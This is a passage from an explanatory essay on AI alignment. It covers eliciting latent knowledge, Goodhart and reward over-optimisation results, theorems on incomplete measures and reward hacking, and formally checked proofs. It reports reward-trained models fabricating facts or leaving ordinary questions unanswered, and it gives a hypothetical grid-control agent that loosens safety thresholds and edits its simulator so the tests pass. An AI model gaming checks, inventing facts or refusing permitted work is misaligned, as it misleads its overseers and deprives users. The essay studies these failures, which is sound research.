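One proposed remedy is to find examples on which the human simulator would be wrong. A trusted person operates the vault by hand, tries to deceive other people who are watching, and then labels the examples truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses a person could discover. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and uses 9. The observers think of weaknesses 12, 17 and 90, find no sign that any of them was used, and conclude that nobody has tampered with the camera. The human simulator, which imitates the observers,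 gives the same wrong answer and loses points, while the direct translator doesn't.

Christiano and colleagues answer this with a reporter that simulates a far more careful observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. It also gets the operator's examples right, so it again scores as highly as the translator. It fails only when the AI uses something people don't know about, such as a property of transistors that corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. An operator can't produce training examples of a trick that no person understands. People could learn more with help from other AI systems, but Christiano and colleagues argue that teaching them everything the vault AI knows might take much more computing power than training the vault AI did.

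They therefore also try to make training favour the translator when both reporters give the same answers, much as Cohen hoped that corrections might make an agent disregard the proximal model. One idea is to penalise complexity, since the simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning and the translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's model of the world becomes larger and stranger, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so past some point the penalty would favour the simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because the simulator gives the same answer for a real diamond and a convincing fake, but a reporter could earn that reward by adding random variation.

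Christiano and colleagues give up on a method as soon as they can describe one coherent situation in which it fails, even an unlikely one, because they want a method that still works for AI much more capable than people. Their counterexamples therefore show that the methods aren't guaranteed to work, but they don't show how often a real system would become a human simulator.

### Work since the 2021 report

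In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that within a year they would make significant progress towards a solution or at least understand clearly why the problem was hard. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduced the Alignment Research Center's next approach, which looks at why an AI predicts that a camera will show a diamond. If the usual reason is that the diamond is there, a prediction produced in some other way should raise an alarm, even if nobody can say how it was produced.

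*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says the approach is "mostly on the back burner" and that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a little over a year, explained in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) why he had become sceptical of its research. By then ARC had taken up a narrower goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as understanding a neural network's outputs better than random sampling can. One of its best results so far is a method that estimates the average output of a simple type of network from its weights. Averaged over random choices of weights, the method is more efficient than running the network on many random inputs.

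Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers unnecessary. ARC plans to find explanations of why trained networks behave as they do, use these to predict how the networks will behave in new situations, and use the predictions to train them better. The plan depends on explanations being not much harder to find than the behaviour they explain, which he thinks is less likely than not. He thinks the work is needed because recent evidence makes it look more likely that penalising bad behaviour produces models that still seek reward and try harder to avoid the penalties.

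Other researchers have had some success at extracting hidden knowledge from language models. In work listed by MATS, a research training programme, the most effective technique was to write the beginning of a model's answer and let the model continue until it revealed its secret. Methods that examine the model's internal workings also helped, but less. Unlike the people watching the SmartVault, these experimenters could check the answers, because they knew the secrets. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic still counted eliciting latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

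Even if the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) tools work, an AI's designers will need to choose what to train it towards. The researcher who described ARC's agenda in 2026 wants an AI that improves the world as its user will eventually judge it, without influencing the user to judge it favourably. Building such an AI is a version of Demski's hard problem of wireheading, and the researcher says it calls for decoupled feedback. He considers this problem the most neglected part of ARC's agenda and expects nobody there will be able to test a solution for years.

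## How accurate must an evaluation be before it is safe to maximise?

An agent can safely maximise a score that is never far wrong. Suppose the gemmologist's rating of every possible plan is within 5 of the number of diamonds the plan would make. If the best plan would make 100 diamonds, its rating is at least 95. The agent chooses the plan with the highest rating, so the chosen plan is also rated at least 95 and makes at least 90 diamonds. The designers therefore lose at most 10 diamonds, which is twice the largest possible error.

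The general proof takes one line. Let V(p) be the true value of plan p and U(p) its score, and suppose the two never differ by more than e. If p* is the plan with the highest true value and p′ is the plan with the highest score, then

V(p′) ≥ U(p′) − e ≥ U(p*) − e ≥ V(p*) − 2e

The first and last steps use the limit on the error. The middle step holds because no plan scores higher than p′.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has used this argument against the common view that every imperfect measure fails if an agent optimises it hard enough. He says that Goodhart problems come from poor generalisation, not approximation. A score is safe to maximise if it is roughly right everywhere, and dangerous if it is roughly right in familiar cases but badly wrong in others. For example, a test for diamonds might work in a jeweller's shop but fail in a moissanite factory.

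The proof doesn't depend on what the agent wants, how clever it is or how many plans it considers. Evaluation-child could spend his whole life looking for mistakes in his model of his mother, and if none exceeded e, he would still choose a plan within 2e of the best one. A plan might owe its top score to an error, as Turner's argument supposes, but it would still be nearly as good as the best plan. The bound also applies to an agent with a slightly wrong direct goal. An AI that counts hard clear stones fails because its count is wrong by 1,000 in a vault of 1,000 moissanites.

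So the dispute depends on whether an evaluator's error stays small over every plan that an agent can find. Testing can't easily settle this, because an evaluator with a low average error on familiar plans may still have an enormous error on a strange one. If the score is the number an inspector types, the agent could also plan to drug him, and his error on that plan could be as large as the largest number he can type. Capping the score doesn't help much. On a scale from 0 to 10, no error can exceed 10, but the bound then allows a loss of 20, which is twice the range of the scale.

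An evaluation is safe to maximise if its error is small for every plan, but it doesn't have to be that accurate. It can be badly wrong about every plan and still rank the best one first, as it would if it doubled every plan's true score.

### The optimizer's curse in numbers

Random errors can also be fairly harmless, even if their size has no limit. Suppose the true values of plans follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator adds to each value an independent error with the same distribution, and the agent chooses the plan with the highest score.

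The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* shows that the highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average, so the winner of 10 plans has an expected score of 1.41 × 1.54, or 2.18. Its expected true value is half of that, or 1.09, because the errors vary as much as the true values, as they did in the ore samples.

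| Plans compared | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | Expected true value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

As the number of plans grows, the winner's true value falls further below both its score and the true value of the best plan. But the winner of a million plans is much better than the winner of ten. An agent that knew about the curse could halve every score to get an unbiased estimate, but this wouldn't change the order of the plans, so the agent would make the same choice.

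*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a more general formula. If the true value V and the error X are independent and normally distributed, true value makes up a share Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) of the amount by which the winner's score exceeds the average, where Var is the variance. If the errors are spread three times as widely as the true values, the share is a tenth. Maximising the score is then inefficient, but a higher score still means a better plan on average.

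### Light and heavy tails

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. Of the errors that are at least four standard deviations above average, less than 1% are at least five above. An evaluator's errors may not be normally distributed, since a person who falls for a trick might type any number. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), worked out how much the distribution of errors matters.

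They also take the score to be true value V plus an independent error X. They model optimisation as picking at random from the plans that score at least t, then raise t without limit. The result depends on the *tail* of the error, which describes how quickly the probability of an error larger than x shrinks as x grows. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(sx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive s. Otherwise it is light. Leaving out some technical conditions, they prove that:

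- If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, as with normal or bounded errors, and there is no limit on how good a plan can be, then the expected true value E[V | V + X ≥ t] rises without limit.
- If the error is heavy-tailed, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the tail of true value, then E[V | V + X ≥ t] eventually falls back to E[V], the average over all plans.

As an example of the second result, suppose true value is still standard normal, but the probability of an error above x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. A plan can score 10 by having a true value of about 10, which happens about once in 10²³ plans, or an error of about 10, which happens once in a thousand. Nearly all plans that score above 10 therefore have a huge error and an ordinary true value. Plans that score above 3 have an expected true value of about 1.3, so some selection helps, but this expected value falls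 to about 0.3 for plans that score above 10 and 0.03 for those above 100.

If true value has a much heavier tail than the evaluator's error, strong selection finds good plans instead. Thomas and Kwa apply this to people who use an untrusted AI to write alignment proposals and keep the ones they rate highest. Nobody knows how the quality of such proposals is distributed, so Thomas and Kwa recommend looking for an evaluator whose errors are light-tailed.

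They also point out that independence is a strong assumption. Complicated plans tend to have larger effects and to be harder to judge, so their true values and the evaluator's errors about them probably both vary more. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show how easily the good result can fail without independence. Suppose true value has a standard normal distribution, and the evaluator is exactly right about every plan with a true value above 1 or below −1. On the plans in between, it makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. These errors are light-tailed and average zero for every true value.

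If the evaluator made the same errors on all plans, selecting for higher scores would find better plans. But when it judges exceptional plans perfectly and still makes errors on ordinary ones, almost all the highest scores go to ordinary plans that it overrates. Kwa and colleagues state that the winner's expected true value tends to 0. The limit is 1, because the ordinary plans with true values closest to 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score. Whether the limit is 0 or 1, the value stops rising, so making an evaluator more accurate about the best plans can make the results worse.

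### What "catastrophic" means

Thomas and Kwa call the heavy-tailed result catastrophic because selection achieves nothing. In their model, selection can't make the outcome worse. When error and true value are independent, a good plan is at least as likely as a bad one to pass the threshold, so the plans that pass are on average no worse than plans chosen at random.

One reader objected that this isn't very bad, since it only returns people to where they started. An AI company might read the theorem as proof that optimisation does no harm in the worst case. The reply was that the name alludes to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses its skill at an old task when it learns a new one, and not to a global disaster. The reply was also that an average outcome could still be terrible if the AI is powerful, since it might mean putting the world irreversibly into a random state.

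Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use a stronger definition that separates these two kinds of average. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward function may rearrange the whole world. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two levels, which means the result is worse than having an AI that knows nothing.

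They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with almost any fixed goal about outcomes will end up below the threshold. The designers can prevent this only by providing an impractical amount of information about what they want or by limiting the agent's capabilities. If they describe their preferences in k bits, the agent's reward function can't contain more than k bits of information about the true one. This applies to reward functions learned from human choices as well as those written by hand.

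### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Companies that train language models on human feedback usually try to limit these errors by keeping the trained model close to the one they started with. They first train a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and then train the language model to maximise

E[U] − β × KL

Here E[U] is the average score from the reward model and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the old model's. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability of giving an answer to the old model's, averaged over the new model's answers. The penalty discourages large moves, in the hope that the reward model is accurate about answers like those it saw in training.

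Kwa and colleagues prove that limiting a new model's divergence from the old one can fail completely when scores are heavy-tailed. For any average score and any divergence above zero, some model achieves at least that score while staying within that divergence. Suppose the old model's answers score above x with probability 1/x³. A new model could give answers that score above 1,000 one time in 100 and otherwise behave as before. This would raise its average score by at least about 10, with a divergence of roughly 0.15. If it instead gave answers that score above a million one time in 100,000, the gain would be at least as large, but the divergence would be only about 0.0003. If the enormous scores are errors, the new model is hardly any more useful than the old one.

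If scores are light-tailed, a small divergence allows only a small gain in score, so this trick doesn't work. If the errors are also independent of true value, and there is no limit on how good an answer can be, weakening the penalty on divergence produces better and better answers. The theorem about heavy tails shows only that these bad models exist, and Kwa and colleagues note that training might not find them.

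A different penalty can prevent the trick. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the chi-squared divergence, which squares each change in probability and divides the result by the original probability. This makes the penalty very large for producing rare answers more often. In the example above, the penalty would be about 100,000 for the first version of the trick and about 100 million for the second. But the new model can't do anything the old model almost never did, so the old model has to be capable already.

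Kwa and colleagues investigated which case applies in practice by examining the scores that two open reward models gave to text. The scores of 16,000 answers from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for strings of text that would get unusually high scores. If a model used the best of these strings 1% of the time, its divergence would be more than 13 and its average score would rise by less than 0.03. Both results suggest light tails. If the errors are also independent, more optimisation should keep improving the answers, but in experiments it often eventually makes them worse. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors aren't independent.

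### Measured over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments in 2022, with models from the GPT-3 family. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against a smaller reward model and checked the results with the gold model.

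They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and keeps the one that scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit the gold score:

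- best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The numbers α and β depend on the reward model and the method, and this β isn't the penalty strength. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α / 2β. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or choosing from about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

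Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, so the more capable model didn't exploit the errors any sooner. The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues noted that the optimizer's curse with normal errors can't explain the decline after the peak, because the gold score would then always rise with the reward model's score.

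Later work found the same pattern in other kinds of training, though not always. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. A 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, summarised in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), found that when a model selects among its answers, true reward can either rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise.

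Two studies from 2026 found clear declines in performance while reward rose. *Rubric Dropout* trained a model on medical questions and rewarded it for meeting a written list of criteria. The model's score on those criteria rose to 72%, but its score on a separate gold measure peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. *Better Call Reward* trained a model to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% as its reward increased. By the end of training, it used more citations and legal jargon and was much less accurate than before.

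More human feedback raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Over that range, a 500-fold increase in M raises √(log M) by only 40%. They also prove that in a simplified model, the possible gain is at most proportional to the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of M, whichever is smaller. So designers who let a model move further from its starting point need exponentially more comparisons to benefit. They compare the process to picking the best of many normal draws with noisy feedback, which is similar to the calculation of the optimizer's curse. Designers can also retrain the reward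 model on new feedback as they go. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models against two reward models, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama. Between 41% and 66% of the increase in reward had no matching increase in gold score. However, the gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, which they attribute to the KL penalty.

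The two reward models each agreed with the gold label on 79.8% of the test comparisons. But the Qwen one rewarded confident detail, and models trained against it invented facts about nonexistent books, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests. The Llama one rewarded the appearance of diligence, and models trained against it left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. Designers couldn't have predicted from the accuracy figure which of these failures to expect.

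## Does maximising an incomplete measure always end badly?

The reward models in these experiments misjudged some of the answers they scored. A measure can also be accurate about everything it covers but leave something out. A perfect count of the diamonds in a vault doesn't include the health of the factory's workers or the cleanliness of the river next to the factory. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens to the things left out when an AI maximises such a measure.

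They describe the world with L numerical features, and more of each is better. True utility depends on all L features, but the designers give the AI a measure that depends on only J of them. Each feature has a lowest possible value. They represent limited resources with a cost function C that rises with every feature, and the AI can reach only states s where C(s) ≤ 0. The AI changes the world gradually until the measure is as high as it can be.

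Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every feature the measure leaves out is at its lowest possible value in that state. Suppose the river were still fairly clean in the final state. The AI could let it get slightly dirtier, which wouldn't affect the measure, and use the resources this frees to make more diamonds. That would raise the measure, so the state couldn't have been final.

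Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about four features: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. The designers tell the system to maximise revenue plus engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and nothing can fall below 0. The four values add up to 16 at first, and their total can rise to 20, with each at 5, as the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement. The total then falls to about 14, because revenue and engagement end at about 7 each and the other two end at 0.

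The proof requires that lowering a left-out feature always frees resources for the measured ones. This isn't true if the left-out feature helps produce what the AI is counting. If sick workers make fewer diamonds, an AI that counts only diamonds has a reason to keep them healthy, at least until machines can replace them.

The theorem also covers evaluation goals. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth points out that the proof still works when true utility depends only on a feature x and the measure only on a different feature y. Let x be the number of diamonds and y the figure the inspector types. If making diamonds uses up resources that the AI could instead use to raise the figure, the AI ends up making as few diamonds as possible. The theorem doesn't apply if the figure can rise only when there are more diamonds.

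### When the losses are serious

Losing the left-out features may not matter much if they contribute little to true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which the losses have no limit. For any number u, the states that the cost function allows and that have a true utility of at least u must form a *compact* (closed and bounded) set, ignoring any lower limits on the features. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must either exhaust the resources or bring true utility below u.

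They prove that if this compactness condition holds and a left-out feature can fall far enough, maximising any incomplete measure eventually brings true utility down to u or lower, however low u is. They also prove the converse, so if the condition doesn't hold, the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete measure. The condition tends to hold when each further increase in a feature adds less value or takes more resources than the last.

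Neth tests the condition on a world with two features, such as happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, the measure is x alone, neither feature can fall below 0, and resources limit the AI to states where

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

True utility, x + y, is highest when x and y are both about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An AI that maximises x ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, so true utility is about 4.25. That is a fall from 6 if the world starts at (3, 3), but a slight rise from 4 if it starts at (2, 2). In the second case, the AI could raise x to 4 while y is still 2, for a true utility of 6. It would then give up all the beauty (y) to raise happiness (x) by another 0.25.

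Neth objects that the compactness condition is too weak to show that maximising the measure makes things worse than they were. The condition holds in this world, but maximising the measure from (2, 2) doesn't make things worse, because beauty can't fall below 0. If beauty could fall to −10, the total would end at about −5.7.

Neth also objects that the condition is too strong, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose true utility is 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks every state just as x + y does, so moving from (3, 3) to the state with the most happiness still makes things worse. But the set of states is no longer compact. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since utility that can't fall below 0 can't fall without limit, and here it falls only from 0.998 to 0.986. Neth's point is that maximising a measure can do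 ordinary harm even when the condition for unlimited harm isn't met.

He proposes two conditions in its place:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every reachable state with the highest true utility, at least one left-out feature is above its lowest value.
- *Actual Balance*: some left-out feature is above its lowest value at the start, and every reachable state in which that feature is at its lowest is worse than the start.

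Together with the first theorem, Minimal Balance implies that an AI that maximises the measure won't end in the best state. Actual Balance implies that the AI will end in a worse state than it started in. In the example, Minimal Balance holds because the best state has plenty of beauty. Actual Balance holds if the world starts at (3, 3), since no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but not if it starts at (2, 2). Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, so people who doubt that value can be measured on a scale can still use it.

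Neth also calculates how much utility the designers lose by using the measure. They end up 2.39 below the best state, so finding and maximising true utility would be worth sacrificing up to that much utility. Compared with their starting state, they lose 1.75 if they start at (3, 3) and gain 0.25 if they start at (2, 2).

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its own conclusion, since it amounts to saying that the state the AI is heading towards is worse than the one it started from. But people can check it in a particular case. Neth finds it plausible because the current world seems fairly balanced. For an AI that could turn the whole planet into a diamond factory, the left-out features include breathable air, and hardly anyone would give that up for more diamonds. However, the theorem describes only where the AI ends up, not how soon it gets there. A weaker AI might make useful diamonds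 for years without getting close to that state.

The harm also depends on the designers never changing the measure. In the recommendation example, the resources needed grow with the square of each feature, so at the start a small increase in diversity takes seven times as many resources as the same increase in revenue. So revenue plus engagement is a good measure until all four features reach 5. The designers should then stop or choose another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under some further assumptions, designers who keep updating the measure this way reach the best possible state, as long as the AI holds the left-out features constant at each stage. Neth replies that the designers would need to measure every feature and know how much each one matters, and people use incomplete measures mainly because they can't do this.

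### Measures that never rank two policies backwards

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a property that would make a measure much safer to maximise. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and its value under a reward function is its expected total reward. Two reward functions are *hackable* if some policy A has a higher value than some policy B under one function and a lower value under the other. Otherwise the pair is *unhackable*, even if two policies tie under one function and not under the other. If a measure and the true reward were unhackable, switching to a policy that scored higher on the measure could never lower the true reward, however the AI found that policy.

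Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the designers reward it only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, the measure is unhackable, because the kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms. If they reward it only for cleaning the attic, the measure is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although cleaning those two is worth 2.

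But even the measure that covers two rooms becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose policy A cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, while policy B always cleans the kitchen. The measure gives A an expected score of 0.5 and B a score of 0. Their true values are 0.5 and 1, so the measure ranks them backwards.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is nearly unavoidable over the set of all policies. An unhackable pair must either rank every policy in the same order or include a function that gives every policy the same value. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of these frequencies. If two functions have different directions, some small change of policy raises its value under one and lowers it under the other. Considering only policies that are nearly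 the best according to the measure doesn't help, because there is still room for small changes.

If there are only finitely many policies, such as the eight ways to choose which rooms to clean, small changes of this kind aren't possible. For this case, Skalse and colleagues show how to construct an unhackable measure. They gradually alter the true reward function until two policies that it ranked differently are tied. The resulting measure is unhackable because it doesn't reverse the order of any pair.

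*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a necessary condition to this theorem: the policies' frequencies must not all lie on a single line. With only two policies, for example, a tie gives every policy the same value, which makes the measure useless. The theorem shows only that an unhackable measure exists, and the construction starts from the true reward function, which the designers don't have.

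A hackable measure can still be harmless. The robot that maximises its score for the attic and the bedroom will clean both rooms, so it earns at least 2 of the 3 points, even though the score ranks some random policies backwards. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict. A measure for washing dishes might count as hackable because it gives a low score to a policy that solves climate change, but a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find that policy.

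Laidlaw and colleagues use a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares with this one. Under their definition, a measure is hackable only if it correlates with true reward under some reference policy, but the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. If the reference robot cleans each room half the time, it earns 1.5 on average. Maximising the measure for the attic and the bedroom earns no less than that, so the measure isn't hackable.

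### Why true reward can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses the same space of frequencies to explain why true reward often rises before it falls. The points that represent possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Training on a measure moves the policy's point through this solid in roughly the direction that raises the measure fastest. If the angle between the measure and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, both rise at first. Eventually the point reaches a face and has to slide along it, which keeps raising the measure but may lower the true reward.

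For example, suppose a point moves on a flat map with coordinates (east, north). The measure is its distance east, and the true reward is its distance east plus its distance north. A slanting wall keeps 2 × east + north from exceeding 4, and north can't go below −2. From (0, 0), the point moves east until it meets the wall at (2, 0), where the measure and the true reward are both 2. It then slides along the wall to (3, −2), and the measure rises to 3 while the true reward falls to 1. In a solid with many faces, the path can bend many times, and the true reward may start to fall at any bend.

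Karwowski and colleagues looked for this effect in 30,400 cases, using small artificial environments such as grids and trees, and measures that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. True reward fell before the end of optimisation in 19.3% of cases. This is strong evidence that not every imperfect measure fails in this way. But the 19.3% figure includes drops of any size, and the environments were far simpler than the real world, so it is a poor guide to how often an advanced AI would cause serious harm.

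They also propose a rule for stopping training in time. The designers need an upper limit θ on the angle between the measure and the true reward. Training stops when the measure's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the gain in its steepest direction. On the map, θ is 45 degrees, so sin θ is about 0.71. Moving east gains 1 per unit, so training continues. Sliding along the wall gains only about 0.45 per unit, so training stops at the wall with a true reward of 2.

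The rule prevented a drop in every experiment, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses this reward because the designers know how large the angle might be but not the direction of the true reward. If the true reward on the map were east minus north, it would also be 45 degrees from the measure, and sliding along the wall would raise it from 2 to 5, but the rule would still stop training at the wall. If the designers set θ too low, the rule may offer no protection.

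### Impossibility results from 2025 and 2026

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) argues that reward hacking is inevitable whenever an evaluation covers only some of the qualities that people care about. In the paper's model, an agent divides a limited amount of effort among these qualities, guided partly by the evaluation and partly by the designers' real priorities. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts too little effort into the qualities that the evaluation ignores, and so does less well than it could.

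This kind of inevitable loss can be small. Suppose an agent has 100 units of effort to divide between two equally important qualities, accuracy and clarity, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The best division is 50 units each, for a total quality of 14.1. If the evaluation measures only accuracy and influences the agent as much as the real priorities do, the agent spends 80 units on accuracy and 20 on clarity. The total is then 13.4, which is about 5% lower but still much better than having no agent.

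Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents get more tools, because the evaluation should also cover how the tools work together, and the number of pairs rises from 45 with ten tools to 4,950 with a hundred. To the objection that one evaluator could judge the whole result, they reply that a single score conveys only one dimension of quality. This is unconvincing, because true value in their own model is a single number that adds up all the qualities, and an agent that maximised it would divide its effort perfectly. The loss comes from leaving qualities out of the score, however many numbers the evaluator reports.

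More alarmingly, Marklund and colleagues predict catastrophe from very capable agents with fixed goals. Their example is a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and then edits the simulator to keep the code passing.

Their main theorem shows that a safe goal must contain at least D/p bits of information about the designers' preferences. p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how much better a safe result is than the result of maximising a random goal. If safety requires an average reward of 0.5 and a random goal yields about 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits,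 or 0.3 megabytes, which designers could easily supply.

The theorem is therefore alarming only if good outcomes are much rarer than this. Marklund and colleagues think they are, and suggest that it might take terabytes to specify one safe outcome, and that a safe goal might have to cover millions or billions of such outcomes in case some turn out to be impossible. They also assume that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learned a poisoned river is bad would learn nothing about a poisoned lake. In a second version of the theorem, the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work.

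More hopefully, they also prove that however little information the designers can supply, there is some measure that will lead to an improvement on the starting level if the agent optimises it only gently. This holds only if some policies that look equally good in advance are really better than others.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the argument of Skalse and colleagues to an agent whose reward function is right but whose model of the world is wrong. If the agent can choose from a large enough set of policies, its model will rank some pair of them backwards, unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all equally good. This can happen even when the agent's direct goal is correct, but as with the cleaning robot, the policy it chooses may still be good.

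Other recent results are less sweeping than they sound. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) contains a theorem named "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but the theorem shows only that true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation increases, so true reward can keep rising. In *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), whether strong optimisation does harm depends on how heavy the tails of the measure's errors are.

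### What "always" means

The theorems differ in what they guarantee, and only some of them guarantee that the world ends up worse than it started.

| Conditions | What always follows | Worse than the start? |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering a left-out feature always frees resources for the measure, and the process settles | Left-out features end at their lowest values | Not necessarily |
| The compactness condition holds, and a left-out feature can fall far enough | True utility falls to any chosen level or below | Yes, if the chosen level is below the start |
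| The process settles and Minimal Balance holds | The AI misses the best state | Not necessarily |
| The process settles and Actual Balance holds | True utility ends below its starting level | Yes |
| The AI can make any small change to its policy, and the measure is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward | The measure ranks some pair of policies backwards | Not necessarily |
| The evaluation ignores some qualities and partly drives behaviour | The agent neglects those qualities | Not necessarily |
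| The values of outcomes are independent, the goal is fixed and contains too little information, and the agent is very capable | The expected result is catastrophic | Yes |

None of these conditions concerns the agent's motive. An AI that sincerely wanted only diamonds would use up the air as readily as one that wanted a high score from an inspector who counts only diamonds. The theorems therefore give reason to worry about any incomplete goal that a powerful AI pursues without limit, but they don't support Turner's claim that evaluation goals differ in kind from other goals.

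## Can the intended quantity be written down exactly?

The theorems about incomplete measures don't apply if designers can write down everything they want, which is possible in a few fields. In chess, for example, the rules define checkmate as a win, so a program that searches for checkmate can't find a position that counts as a win without being one. It could only cheat by interfering with the computer that applies the rules.

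Mathematical proof is a more useful example. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one checked completely, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that mathematicians leave it to a computer, most often to a program called Lean. A small part of Lean, the kernel, accepts or rejects each proof. If the kernel is right about every possible text, its largest error e is zero, and so is the bound of 2e on what an agent can lose by maximising a score.

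AI systems have proved major theorems under this kind of evaluation. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns the *permanent*, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the permanent is ad + bc, while the better-known determinant is ad − bc. With 20 rows, each formula has about 2.4 billion billion terms. A fast method can calculate the determinant without going through them all, and Valiant conjectured that no such method exists for the permanent.

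Anthropic's proof, as Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes it, shows that calculating the permanent of a table with n rows by addition and multiplication takes at least

e^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

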